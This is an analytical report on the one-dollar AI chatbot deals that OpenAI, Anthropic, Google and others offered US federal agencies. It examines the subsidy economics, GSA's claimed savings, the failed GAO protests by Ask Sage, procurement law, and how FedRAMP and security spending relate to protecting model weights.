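Most outside observers assumed the companies were after future business. Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025), published on the day of Anthropic's offer, called the nearly free deals a bet on profitable government contracts later. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* suggested that a foothold in federal agencies might matter more to these unprofitable companies than a year's revenue. It compared this to the benefit SpaceX and Palantir had gained from government work. Being able to name a federal agency as a customer also helps a company sell to banks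 and hospitals, particularly those that worry about confidential data.

FedScoop also reported that the offers came after technology executives had spent months trying to improve their relations with the Trump White House and influence its policies. A cheap offer that let GSA announce progress on the president's AI plan would have helped with that, even if it never led to a sale.

Mike Horton, who was the Department of Transportation's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, told FedScoop that the companies wanted agencies to build their work around the tools so that leaving would take too much time and effort once the price went up. Horton added that the companies were not covering the cost of connecting the tools to agency systems.

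On the last point, Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, said that an agency that paid full price for a license would still have to pay for any integration it needed. Murphy is right that the discount didn't create this cost, but it could still lead more agencies to take it on, because a free license makes a project look cheaper than it is.

Nobody outside the companies has produced an internal plan showing what they hoped to earn, but the published terms make later sales the most convincing of these motives. Google included a paid renewal in its offer from the start, Microsoft published prices for two further years, and OpenAI sold credits and support alongside the $1 subscription. Companies that only wanted to help the government or please the president would have had less need to plan for the second year.

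### What the offers promised about security

Most of the security promises concerned agencies' data. OpenAI wrote that it would not train its models on federal users' inputs or outputs, a policy it already applied to business customers. In its guide to the offer, Carahsoft added that agencies' data would stay in the United States. For Claude for Enterprise, the reseller promised encryption and no training on customers' data.

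The announcements also cited FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses and authorizes cloud services for agencies. It rates services Low, Moderate or High, according to how much harm a breach could do. Claude for Government supported work at the High level, so agencies could use it for law enforcement records and other sensitive but unclassified data. Microsoft already had High authorization for its main cloud services but was still waiting for it for Copilot.

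GSA wrote that Google Cloud Platform products had FedRAMP High authorization, but that referred to the infrastructure underlying Gemini for Government. According to FedScoop, Gemini for Government received a Low authorization of its own only in early 2026, at about the same time as ChatGPT Enterprise. GSA described FedRAMP-aligned Grok subscriptions as an upgrade, so xAI's initial 42-cent version evidently did not meet that standard.

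Some features helped protect the government's own systems. Google included tools for controlling who could use Gemini and for detecting threats. Microsoft's agreement, which included the free Copilot, also halved the price of Sentinel, its security monitoring service. In each case the agency received protection from the supplier, much as it had under Microsoft's earlier free upgrade.

None of the announcements or purchase guides contained a term about protecting model weights. At most, the FedRAMP controls may protect the copy of a model that runs in an authorized cloud, but not the copies on the developer's own machines.

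## Who subsidized whom while the price was one dollar

If the agency's staff used the chatbot at all, the computing cost the developer far more than a dollar, so a one-dollar sale could not have paid for any of its security that year. It is harder to know how much the developer lost and whether the loss affected its security. GSA's widely quoted figure of $1.4 billion in savings does not show either.

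### What one sale can contribute

The most that a sale can add to a developer's security spending is:

S = P − C − R + T

P is the price the developer receives after any reseller takes its share. C is the cost of the extra computing and support needed to serve this customer. It excludes training costs because the developer would have trained the model anyway. R is the cost of meeting requirements that apply because the customer is the government, such as FedRAMP authorization. T is any payment tied to security, such as a separately priced item for hardening a data center.

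S is an upper limit, because managers may spend a surplus on something else. When S is negative, the developer has to cover the difference from other funds. Some of the spending in R may itself improve security, but then the developer is paying for it.

At the nominal prices, P was at most $1 per agency, and the published terms included no payment for security, so T was zero. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products through OneGov, according to GovExec's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). If every order had been for a one-dollar subscription, the developers would have earned little more than $120 in total, before the reseller's share. OpenAI's paid credits and support packages would add to P, but neither OpenAI nor GSA has announced how much agencies spent on them.

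### An agency of 10,000 users

Ask Sage, an AI company that challenged the deals, argued that commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, according to Bell (2025), in *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*. For an agency with 10,000 users, a year at those prices comes to:

10,000 × 12 × $20 = $2.4 million

10,000 × 12 × $35 = $4.2 million

Suppose that serving these users costs the developer between 30% and 60% of the list price. The lowest and highest results are:

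0.30 × $2.4 million = $0.72 million

0.60 × $4.2 million = $2.52 million

The developer receives $1, so S is between about −$0.7 million and −$2.5 million, and the cost of meeting government requirements lowers it further. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the extended Claude offer as $1 per user. At that price, the developer would receive $10,000, which barely changes S.

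The 30% to 60% range is an assumption, but Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 in the prospectus for its stock offering (the S-1), provide a rough check. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion, or 48% of revenue, on computing. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned 67 cents for each dollar of infrastructure costs, which put those costs at about 150% of revenue. Claude was available to agencies for $1 in both quarters.

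These totals cover all of Anthropic's customers and may include computing used to train new models, so they could well overstate the cost of serving an agency. But if the ratio for serving alone was close to the 2025 ratio, a full-price customer would not have covered the cost of its own computing, and an ordinary sale would have contributed nothing to security either.

ChatGPT Enterprise was also already available to the government at a lower price, $191 per user per year on the Multiple Award Schedule, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, the agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1.91 million for the year. Under the serving costs assumed above, the developer's result would have ranged from a $1.2 million gain to a $0.6 million loss. So it isn't clear that the normal federal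 price would have left much money for security.

The cost of serving an agency also depends on whether the developer has spare computing capacity. If it has already paid for machines that would otherwise sit idle, letting an agency use them costs little more than the electricity. If it is short of machines, the agency displaces other customers, and the real cost is the revenue they would have brought in. Tully reported that Anthropic had committed to $630 billion in computing contracts, 70% of it non-cancellable. Developers that buy capacity this way may have some sitting idle for a while and then run badly short soon afterwards.

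### How GSA arrived at $1.4 billion

In September 2026, GSA (2026) put OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion. It attributed about $1.4 billion of this to AI agreements that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is:

$1.4 billion ÷ 3.5 million = $400 per employee

A GSA spokesperson had earlier called the program's savings "real, measurable results," according to GovExec, but an appendix to GSA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* defines OneGov cost savings as the total of "projected savings across the government linked to limited-time offers." GSA's older measure for its other purchasing programs counts savings "realized" by using GSA contracts instead of commercial alternatives.

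GSA has not published the full calculation, but the spokesperson who gave the $191 price also gave an example in which an agency with 1,000 users paid $1 instead of $191,000. If GSA applied the same method to the whole government, it multiplied an earlier price by the number of people covered and subtracted almost nothing. The result of $400 per employee is about twice the old Schedule price for ChatGPT, or close to a full year at the top of Ask Sage's range. GSA may have counted employees with two tools twice, used higher list prices, or counted more than a year, but it did not specify in its announcement.

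Some of the projections may have come from the sellers. According to GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update*, companies proposing new offers had to make their "projected cost savings/avoidance" easy to understand. GSA's performance plan listed the need for "pricing validation" of OneGov savings among the agency's management challenges, along with the poor quality of data combined from many agencies.

The reported savings total also rose unevenly. According to MeriTalk, it was $1.1 billion on April 29, 2026, with nearly 3.4 million users, and a GSA official put it at about $1.18 billion on July 16. Four weeks later it was $1.62 billion, according to Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (2026). The number of people covered grew by only about 100,000 between April and September, so new users can't account for most of the $440 million jump. Agencies may have ordered more products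 for the same staff, or GSA may have received late reports or changed how it calculates savings.

GSA also had a target of $1.5 billion in OneGov savings for fiscal 2026. It had reported $9 million for fiscal 2025, which ended less than two months after the ChatGPT offer. The target gave officials a reason to prefer a generous baseline, though that doesn't make the later figures wrong.

### Why savings are not the developer's cost

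A discount from the list price does not measure what the agency would otherwise have spent. Consider the same agency of 10,000 employees, and suppose that without the offer it would have bought 500 licenses for the staff who most wanted them. (The 500 is invented.) The Schedule price of $191 gives two different savings:

10,000 × $191 = $1.91 million, measured against the price of everything the agency received

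500 × $191 = $95,500, measured against what the agency would have bought

The agency can now spend only the $95,500 on something else. The developer gave up the same amount in revenue, because it would never have sold the other 9,500 licenses. The developer's spending on computing is separate and depends on how much the 10,000 employees use the tool.

GSA's leaders have more or less acknowledged this. When the total was still $800 million, two of them said the savings had come "largely through cost avoidance," according to MeriTalk. Cost avoidance means not paying a bill that one might have faced, so it does not require any agency's spending to fall. An agency that had no plan to buy AI could avoid millions of dollars in costs by accepting a tool for $1.

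Washington Technology's column *GSA's OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025) had raised a similar doubt soon after the deals began. GSA often stated discounts as "up to" some figure and limited who could get them. The column compared GSA's savings estimates to the ceilings on open-ended federal contracts, which can be tens of billions of dollars and which agencies rarely reach.

The official figure could also be too low in one respect. Birgit Smeltzer, the GSA official who announced the $1.62 billion total, said some agencies used OneGov prices to bargain in their own contracts. Those savings might be real reductions in spending, and GSA may not know about them. But they came from other contracts, so they don't help estimate the developers' losses under the one-dollar deals.

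### How many people used the tools

In April 2026 GSA counted nearly 3.4 million "users." The next month Smeltzer said the orders had provided "availability" to about that many people. That term is more accurate, because an employee counts toward the total even without ever opening the program.

FedScoop reported that OpenAI counted over 1 million users across federal, state and local governments. Dividing that by the 3.4 million would not give a rate of use, because the 1 million includes state and local employees and the 3.4 million includes people whose agencies chose Claude or Gemini instead of ChatGPT. Still, the number of federal employees actively using ChatGPT was evidently well below the number with access to some AI tool.

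Use can also grow long after people get access. The Defense Department's GenAI.mil platform had 80,000 users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users about six months later, out of a workforce of 3.5 million. The department's technology chief blamed the slow start on confusion about where to find the tool and what the rules were, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026). If use grew similarly at civilian agencies, the developers' costs would have been low for the first few months of the promotional period and much higher near the end.

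Even "active" users vary widely in how much they use AI. At GSA, 70% of staff regularly used AI, according to FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use*. The performance plan counts a GSA employee as an active user after 10 prompts in a month. Someone who asks ten short questions costs the developer very little, while a programmer who runs a model on code all day can cost a great deal. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, has warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

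If only 3,000 people in the 10,000-user agency used the tool, each about as much as a typical paying subscriber, the developer's serving cost would fall to between $0.2 million and $0.8 million. Savings calculated by GSA's apparent method would stay the same, because it counts unused licenses the same as used ones.

### Investors and other customers paid for government use

The simplest interpretation of these sums is that agencies received a subsidy rather than provided one. They got a service that had some value to them and paid almost nothing for it, while someone else paid for the computing.

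The source of Anthropic's subsidy to the government probably changed during the promotional period. The company's operations used $1.5 billion in cash in the first half of 2025 and generated $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Even excluding stock-based pay and charitable contributions, Anthropic had an operating loss in the first quarter of 2026, followed by a 19% profit margin in the second. While it was losing money, its investors covered any extra cost of serving the government. By mid-2026, its other customers were paying enough to cover the government's use as well.

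Google and Microsoft could pay for their offers out of profits from other businesses. Perplexity presumably had to pay OpenAI and Anthropic when their models answered federal employees' questions. If so, some of its loss was revenue for two companies that were also giving their products away.

One objection is that the agencies gave the developers something other than money in return. Companies sometimes offer a free product to get users' data, but the terms for ChatGPT and Claude for Enterprise ruled out training on that data. The publicity and political goodwill may have been worth more to the developers than the computing cost, but they could pay for a security engineer only if they later brought in money.

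While the price was one dollar, AI developers subsidized the government on any plausible estimate of serving costs, except possibly at agencies that hardly used the tools or bought a lot of extra credits. A developer could show how large its subsidy was by publishing how much computing its federal users consumed and whether that computing would otherwise have been idle. If most of it would have been idle, the government still received a subsidy, but it cost the developer little.

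### The loss as an investment in later sales

Companies often lose money on new customers and earn it back later, so a calculation that stops when the promotional price ends would leave out any later earnings. The *Washington Technology* columnist thought the developers had most likely worked out how to turn the discounts into growth and revenue, and Smeltzer said in August 2026 that OneGov prices "will eventually increase."

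How long repayment takes depends mainly on the gap between the later price and the serving cost. Let p be the later price and c the serving cost, both as shares of the list price. Let f be the fraction of the original use that continues once agencies have to pay. If the promotional price lasted one year, the time needed to recover the loss is:

years to repay = c ÷ (f × (p − c))

The agreements that replaced the one-dollar offers provide two values for p. OpenAI now gives agencies 50% off its token prices, and Anthropic gives 40% off. In the table, f is 1, which assumes that agencies keep using the tools as much as before.

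| Serving cost as a share of list price | Years to repay at 50% off | Years to repay at 40% off |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | Never | 5 |
| 60% | Never | Never |

The calculation is rough because the new discounts apply to tokens, whereas the assumed costs are shares of a subscription price, and computing may be a larger or smaller part of the price of a token. The developer would also recover its loss sooner if computing got cheaper. Still, the table shows how sensitive the investment is to serving cost. OpenAI's agreement was to last 27 months, and at a 50% discount the developer would recover its loss within that time only if serving cost was below about 35% of list price.

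Agencies will probably also use the tools less once they have to pay for each token. In its performance plan, GSA expected them to move from "exploratory uptake to mature, targeted use," which may mean fewer users. If use falls to a third, every figure in the table triples, and even the 1.5 years becomes 4.5. The new agreements require no minimum purchase, so an agency can stop buying at any time.

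Developers benefit when agencies are reluctant to switch tools. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who had studied the promotional prices, told FedScoop's readers through her paper and a webinar that employees get used to a tool and dislike moving their work. She expected agencies to lose bargaining power at renewal. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, was more hopeful. He predicted in December 2025 that the companies would show agencies how much they had used the tools, what that usage cost to run and how much profit the companies wanted. If renewals do work that way, developers will find it difficult to add the previous year's loss to the bill. Federal rules on buying-in are also supposed to stop them from recovering that loss through inflated prices.

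The Transportation Department's contract for Google Workspace is some evidence that OneGov discounts lead to lasting sales, but it is weak evidence that people who tried Gemini for 47 cents will go on to pay for it. FedScoop reported that executives at Google and Carahsoft said the OneGov savings had made the five-year, $89 million contract possible, though both companies had an interest in saying so. Workspace also had an ordinary percentage discount, and departments clearly need email.

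Microsoft's free security upgrade is a closer match to the one-dollar AI deals, because Defense Department customers reportedly all went on to buy it. But a chatbot is easier to give up than a security upgrade.

Usage data could be used to test the investment reading. OpenAI must now give GSA figures on use and cost savings, and the agreement has a one-year checkpoint, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). High paid use among agencies that had taken the $1 offer would support the reading, particularly if similar agencies that had skipped the offer bought much less. Without that comparison, later sales might only reflect growing demand for AI everywhere. Judging whether those sales were profitable would also require the developer's serving costs.

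Even if the one-dollar deals led to profitable renewals, that revenue would have come too late to pay for security during the promotional period. The weights could have been stolen that year, so the developer had to protect them with money from elsewhere.

### Security budgets and the price one customer pays

Gains and losses on federal sales may have little effect on security spending, contrary to what the other two readings assume. Managers could set the security budget based on the threats the company faces and how much money it has in total, in which case the price one customer pays would make almost no difference.

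The size of the forgone revenue is a reasonable test. GSA's $1.4 billion is far too high an estimate of it, because agencies would not have bought subscriptions for everyone who got access. If they would have bought 5% as much, the same proportion as the 500 licenses in the earlier example, the developers together gave up:

0.05 × $1.4 billion = $70 million

In the most extreme case, Anthropic alone would have lost the full $70 million. That is about 0.4% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, which Nolan reported as $16.3 billion, but nearly 6% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, just before the offer, which was only $1.2 billion. The discount was therefore a more serious commitment when Anthropic made it than the later revenue figures suggest.

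Little of the $70 million would have reached the security team. If computing had taken the same share of revenue as it did at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, about $36 million would have remained. If security had received 2% of that, as in the illustration of how purchases fund security, it would have received about $0.7 million. Even if agencies had paid the full $1.4 billion, security would have received about $14 million on the same assumptions, divided among several companies.

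Tully reported that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising $65 billion in late May. A company with that much money is unlikely to protect its model weights poorly for lack of a few million dollars from federal agencies. Its managers could still feel short of money because they had promised so much of it to computing suppliers. But the obstacle would then be how they prioritize security relative to computing, which a slightly higher federal price would not change.

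These numbers come from one developer. OpenAI's finances may differ, and a smaller company such as Perplexity might notice a loss that Google would not. The amounts also leave out the cost of serving the one-dollar deals, which could have been larger than the forgone revenue. If GSA's $1.4 billion is the list value of the access provided, and a third of that access was used as heavily as a paying subscriber would use it, the assumed serving cost of 30% to 60% of list value comes to $140 million to $280 million across all the developers. That is a considerable sum, but small compared with Anthropic's $5.6 billion computing bill for a single quarter.

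Microsoft's record also supports this reading, since its managers neglected the company's own defenses even while it sold billions of dollars of security products. The AI developers' budgets would be better evidence. If their security spending rose after attempted thefts or large investment rounds, and did not change noticeably when the one-dollar deals began or ended, one customer's price probably mattered little. If a company's federal sales team had its own budget for protecting model weights and cut it when revenue disappeared, the price mattered more than these calculations suggest.

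Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon may provide such a test. If the company loses defense sales because of the dispute but keeps increasing its security spending, then federal revenue did not determine its security budget.

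## Legal challenges to the prices, August to December 2025

On August 15, 2025, three days after Anthropic's offer, Ask Sage challenged the one-dollar ChatGPT and Claude deals. Ask Sage, a small Virginia company trying to sell AI to the government for more, filed its protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on disputes about federal contracts. GAO dismissed both protests on December 18 without deciding whether the prices were legal.

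### What Ask Sage alleged

Ask Sage sells a platform through which government customers use AI models. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, is a former chief software officer of the Air Force. According to Federal Compass' *SIBR PHASE III*, the Defense Health Agency bought $1.3 million worth of AI tokens, software licenses and case studies from the company in September 2024, after receiving no other offers. An agency that can get ChatGPT for a dollar has less reason to place such an order. Ask Sage therefore had an interest in stopping the deals, but the protest system depends on companies with that kind of interest, since hardly anyone else has a reason to complain about a low price.

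Chaillan made the company's case in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). He argued that the government must pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on an established catalog or the market. He said volume discounts were fine, but he didn't know "how these got past legal reviews at GSA."

He also objected that nobody knew what the tools would cost after the first year. Ask Sage argued that agencies would become locked in to the cheap products, leaving rivals little chance to compete for the paid contracts that followed.

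The company also alleged that the products lacked the security authorizations agencies needed. This complaint was about the safety of government data, not the protection of model weights. Chaillan said agencies would have to pay the regular fees for secure versions. That was less true of Anthropic's offer, which included a version authorized for sensitive government data. The only security issue the protest against that offer raised was export-control rules, according to GAO.

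Finally, Ask Sage complained that GSA had departed from its own OneGov strategy by going through the reseller Carahsoft. This was true, but departing from a strategy does not by itself violate procurement law. The complaint was also odd because Ask Sage's own products were on the same Carahsoft contract.

GSA did not answer Washington Technology's request for comment. In its reply to the protests, GSA asked GAO to dismiss them, arguing that GAO has no power to review an ordinary change to an existing contract.

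### How GAO reached the dismissals

GAO issued nearly identical decisions, B-423826 for OpenAI and B-423827 for Anthropic. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 authorizes GAO to hear protests about how agencies invite bids and award contracts. GAO generally treats changes to an awarded contract as contract administration, which it does not review.

GAO noted that GSA had added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's contract in June 2024, more than a year before the one-dollar offer. In August 2025, GSA revised only the price list. Ask Sage conceded that it wanted to undo this revision, and it had asked GSA to terminate the part of the contract that covered the one-dollar licenses. GAO concluded that the dispute was about contract administration.

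An exception applies when a change takes a contract beyond its original scope. The added work is then in effect a new purchase, which the agency must open to competition or justify buying from a single source. Otherwise, agencies could avoid competition by adding whatever they liked to old contracts. The exception also applies to GSA's Schedule contracts, despite their simplified ordering procedures, according to a legal analysis on LexBlog. After GSA asked for dismissal, Ask Sage invoked the exception for the first time, arguing that the one-dollar offer was a "material" expansion of Carahsoft's contract.

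GAO did not decide whether that was true, because only an "interested party" can bring a protest, meaning an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract. This contract was between GSA and Carahsoft, and Ask Sage was one of Carahsoft's suppliers. Ask Sage replied that selling through the same contract as OpenAI put it "in the same competitive channel." GAO accepted that the offer might hurt Ask Sage's sales, but held that a supplier's lost sales are not a direct interest. It had applied the same rule in *Team Wendy* in 2019.

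A price cut in a reseller's catalog mostly hurts other companies that make similar products. If those companies also sell through resellers, they cannot challenge the cut under GAO's rules. A rival reseller might have had a better claim to be an interested party, but it would still have had to prove that selling the same software for less was outside the contract's scope, which would have been difficult.

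The courts were not a promising alternative. On August 28, 2025, two weeks after Ask Sage filed its protests, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that Percipient.ai could not sue because it was neither an actual nor a prospective bidder for an intelligence agency's contract. Percipient, which makes image-analysis software, had wanted to supply the agency's contractor.

Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) described the outcome as a defeat on legal technicalities. Chaillan blamed "exploitative loopholes" and predicted that the deals would waste billions of dollars. GAO did not rule on whether the prices were lawful, or on lock-in or security.

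### The protest against Google's offer

Ask Sage also protested Google's 47-cent Gemini offer, raising the same basic issues as in its other two protests. Chaillan confirmed the third protest the day after GSA announced the deal, though the protest was not yet on GAO's docket, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

GAO does not appear to have published a decision on Ask Sage's third protest. Its December decisions dealt only with OpenAI and Anthropic, and those were the only two protests listed in a March 2026 podcast on the subject from The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School (2026), which trains Army lawyers. Ask Sage may have withdrawn the third protest, or GAO may have closed it without publishing an opinion. It would probably have failed for the same reasons as the other two, because Carahsoft also sold the Gemini offer.

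### The rule against buying-in

GAO never reached the merits, so the legality of the prices depends on how one reads the rules, the most relevant of which is the rule on buying-in. FedScoop reported that Tillipman also pointed to the regulation's warning about below-cost pricing.

The rule does not ban low bids. GAO has long held that an agency may accept a below-cost offer for a fixed-price contract if the bidder can do the work. The rule also seems to let the bidder recover the loss through later sales at an ordinary price.

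Take the earlier agency with 10,000 users and a list price of $2.4 million a year, and assume that serving it costs the developer half that:

First year: $1 − $1.2 million = a loss of about $1.2 million

Second year at list price: $2.4 million − $1.2 million = a gain of $1.2 million

The developer has recovered its whole loss, but the agency paid the same price in the second year as any other customer. If the developer had charged the agency $3.6 million while other customers still paid $2.4 million, the case that this was buying-in would be much stronger.

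Even then, the rule might not help the agency much. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 3.5* (2026), the duty to block recovery covers follow-on contracts only if they are "subject to cost analysis," in which officials examine the seller's individual costs and profit. Officials rarely do this for commercial subscriptions, so the duty would seldom apply when an agency renews a chatbot subscription.

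The same rule's more useful advice for AI purchases is that the government should seek a price commitment for as much of the program as practical, for example by agreeing in advance on the price of optional later years. Microsoft's published discounts on Copilot for the second and third years came close to this, but OpenAI and Anthropic offered nothing similar. Chaillan's complaint about the missing later prices therefore matches the government's own advice, but failing to follow that advice does not necessarily make a purchase illegal.

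The rule was at some risk while the Federal Acquisition Regulation was being rewritten in 2025 and 2026, because the rewrite aimed to remove provisions that were neither required by statute nor essential. On September 11, 2025, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had made their offers, the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025) announced new wording for Part 3, which contains the rule. In *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06*, Bradley (2025) told Commerce Department buyers that the new Part 3 kept the old one with "minimal deletions" and would take effect at the department in January 2026.

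The rule on buying-in has probably survived. The official regulation still contained it in March 2026. In June the FAR Council formally proposed its new version of Part 3. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* (2026) described several deletions but did not mention this rule. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that the proposals gave no date for final rules.

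### Whether a commercial price can be too low

Chaillan's argument about catalog prices is weaker than it sounds. The regulation uses the phrase "established catalog or market prices" in defining a commercial service, and that definition helps officials decide which services they can buy under the simpler commercial rules. It does not require them to pay the catalog price, and Chaillan accepted that the government could negotiate discounts.

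A contracting officer must also determine that a price is fair and reasonable. This requirement mainly protects the government from paying too much, so a one-dollar price passes easily. Officials can ask whether a bid is too low to be realistic, but they usually don't have to for a fixed-price contract.

A better argument is that the low price reduced competition. When the deals began, agencies could generally buy anything costing up to $10,000 without seeking competing offers, though GSA told them to get quotes for OneGov purchases anyway. But the threshold makes sense only if cheap purchases have small consequences, which may not be true of software that a whole department could come to depend on. An official who compared only first-year prices would also miss most of what the agency might eventually spend.

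### Gifts and free services

Giving a product away to an agency raises a different problem, because Congress decides how much each agency may spend. An agency that could accept gifts freely might use them to run programs that Congress had declined to fund, so agencies generally may accept gifts only if a statute allows it.

A related law bars agencies from accepting most "voluntary services." Congress added the ban in 1884, according to Bloomberg Government's *If Big Law Works on Trump’s Tariffs, Congress Should Pay For It*. Some agencies had been getting around their spending limits by having staff work extra hours for free, hoping that Congress would pay them afterwards. The ban exempts emergencies that threaten life or property. GAO has also long allowed free services when the provider agrees in writing beforehand not to charge for them, since the provider can't bill the government later.

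Critics of the one-dollar deals similarly worry that free work now will lead to a large bill later. But the 1884 law deals with claims for work already done. When a promotional period ends, the developer has no claim for the past year and can only try to sell the agency another year.

A token price may make the deals safer under both laws. An agency that pays a dollar under a contract has bought something, and courts generally don't consider whether the price was adequate when deciding if a contract is binding. The contract also fixes the charge, so the developer can't ask for more later. The separate ethics rules on gifts to individual employees don't prevent the deals either, because they exempt anything the government obtains under a contract.

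GAO has tolerated arrangements similar to the one-dollar deals, though someone could still object that an agency paying a dollar for $2 million worth of software has accepted a gift. In 2007 GAO found nothing wrong with "no-cost contracts" under which event planners organized agency conferences and earned their money from fees paid by others. The AI developers had no such fees to collect, but they too expected a commercial benefit.

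Microsoft charged agencies nothing for Copilot during the free period, so it could not defend the offer by pointing to a token price. But it restricted the offer to agencies that already paid for its expensive G5 licenses, which made the free Copilot look more like a discount on a larger purchase. Some procurement lawyers had doubted that reasoning when Microsoft used it to defend its earlier security upgrade.

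### How strong the case against the deals was

The one-dollar deals were probably legal. No rule sets a minimum price for commercial software, the contracts fixed what agencies would pay, and agencies could leave when the promotional period ended. Several developers also offered almost the same terms, so it is hard to argue that GSA had given the market to one of them.

Competition among chatbot companies would also weaken an antitrust case. A company suing over predatory pricing in the United States must show that its rival sold below cost and was likely to recover the loss later by charging more than a competitive price. With at least four large companies offering chatbots, none could count on raising its price that far.

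Ask Sage's best argument was about the missing later prices. If a developer had privately planned to overcharge agencies once they could no longer easily leave, its offer would have met the definition of buying-in. Proving such a plan would require the developer's own forecasts, which a competitor can't normally get.

A smaller company may also suffer even if no single competitor comes to dominate the market. Ask Sage had to compete with several products priced at a dollar or less, and it could hardly match those prices without investors willing to cover the loss. American procurement law gives such a company little protection from rivals that can afford to lose more money.

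### A bid of zero euros

The European Union's procurement rules subject very low prices to more scrutiny. The 2014 procurement directive requires a public authority to ask a bidder to explain any bid that looks abnormally low. The authority may reject the bid if the explanation is unsatisfactory, and must reject it if the price is low because the company breaks certain environmental or labor laws.

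In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about a €0 bid. Slovenia's interior ministry had invited bids to provide two years' access to a legal database, and it rejected the bid from a company, Tax-Fin-Lex, because the price was zero. The company argued that winning the contract would still benefit it by giving it access to a new market and a customer it could cite to others.

The court held that a public contract under EU law requires each side to give something in return, and that the benefits Tax-Fin-Lex hoped for were too uncertain to count. But it held that the ministry could not reject the bid merely because the price was zero, and had to treat it as abnormally low and let the company explain.

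A dollar is a payment, and the court did not have to decide whether a token amount would be enough. In a European tender, OpenAI or Anthropic would probably have had to explain how it could serve an entire department at that price. If the company had answered that investors were covering the cost, the authority would have had to judge whether it could reliably provide the service until the contract ended.

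The American rules contain a similar check. Part 9 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, as Bradley described it, requires contractors to show that they have adequate financial resources, technical capability and integrity. But the contractor in the OpenAI and Anthropic deals was Carahsoft, so the check did not normally require GSA to examine the developers' finances.

Even a thorough check of a developer would have covered only its ability to deliver the chatbot. The law on low prices is meant to keep competition fair and protect the government from poor service or inflated bills later. A developer could comply with it while losing money on every federal user and leaving its model weights badly protected.

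## Security conditions in the contracts and who pays to meet them

A developer that sells its chatbot for a dollar may still have to improve its security to make the sale. This is the best reply to the argument that the cheap deals funded nothing. In a hypothetical case, serving an agency costs the developer $1.2 million a year and meeting the government's security requirements costs another $2 million, so the developer loses $3.2 million on the sale. But if a quarter of the compliance spending also makes the model weights harder to steal, the developer has spent $500,000 of its own money on extra protection for them.

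How much of this happened depends on what the government asked for and why a developer would agree to it for a dollar. In August 2025, the main security condition was FedRAMP authorization. GSA also promised standard terms in its OneGov catalog, with "consistent expectations around support, patching, and access controls," but the catalog did not include the terms themselves. GSA did not add an AI-specific clause until October 2026, after the one-dollar ChatGPT offer had ended.

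### What FedRAMP inspects and what it costs

FedRAMP checks a cloud service against a list of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). There are 156 controls at the Low level, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. They cover matters such as who can log in, what the service records, how quickly the provider fixes known flaws and how it responds to a break-in.

The provider first defines the boundary of the system that agencies will use and documents how each security control works inside it. An outside firm then tests the controls and tries to break in. After authorization, the provider must keep scanning for flaws and have the service reassessed every year.

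The provider pays for all of this, including the assessor. GAO reported in 2024 that authorization had cost the agencies and companies it examined between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. The cost depends largely on how much of its service the company has to rebuild. The traditional route often took a year or more, partly because the provider had to find an agency willing to sponsor it. ProPublica described a case in which Microsoft and FedRAMP's reviewers argued for five years over GCC High, a government cloud product.

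In March 2025 FedRAMP introduced a faster route, 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence that a service meets a shorter list of security goals. Providers using it do not need a sponsor. That August, FedRAMP began giving priority to AI chatbots for federal employees' everyday work, so the new route opened to AI developers just as they were making their one-dollar offers.

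The developers started at different security levels. Claude for Government was already at the High level when Anthropic made its offer, while Copilot was still waiting for High and xAI's 42-cent Grok did not meet the standard. ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government did not receive Low until early 2026.

In November 2026, GSA still required only that cloud providers be authorized "or in the process of obtaining authorization," so a listing on its buying page doesn't prove that a product has been authorized. The page listed Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Grok. An agency can also assess a product itself and approve it for its own use.

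OpenAI and Google went through FedRAMP authorization at the Low level while charging agencies almost nothing, which is evidence that a buyer can get security work done without paying for it. However, the companies could also use the authorization to win paying federal customers later, and Low is the least demanding level. GSA let agencies order both companies' products months before either was authorized.

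### Who checks the developers' claims

FedRAMP has fewer people to check this work than it used to. The program was an early target of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. FedRAMP has said it operates "with an absolute minimum of support staff," according to ProPublica. Former employees called the program little more than a rubber stamp. A GSA spokesperson replied that FedRAMP now had "strengthened oversight and accountability mechanisms."

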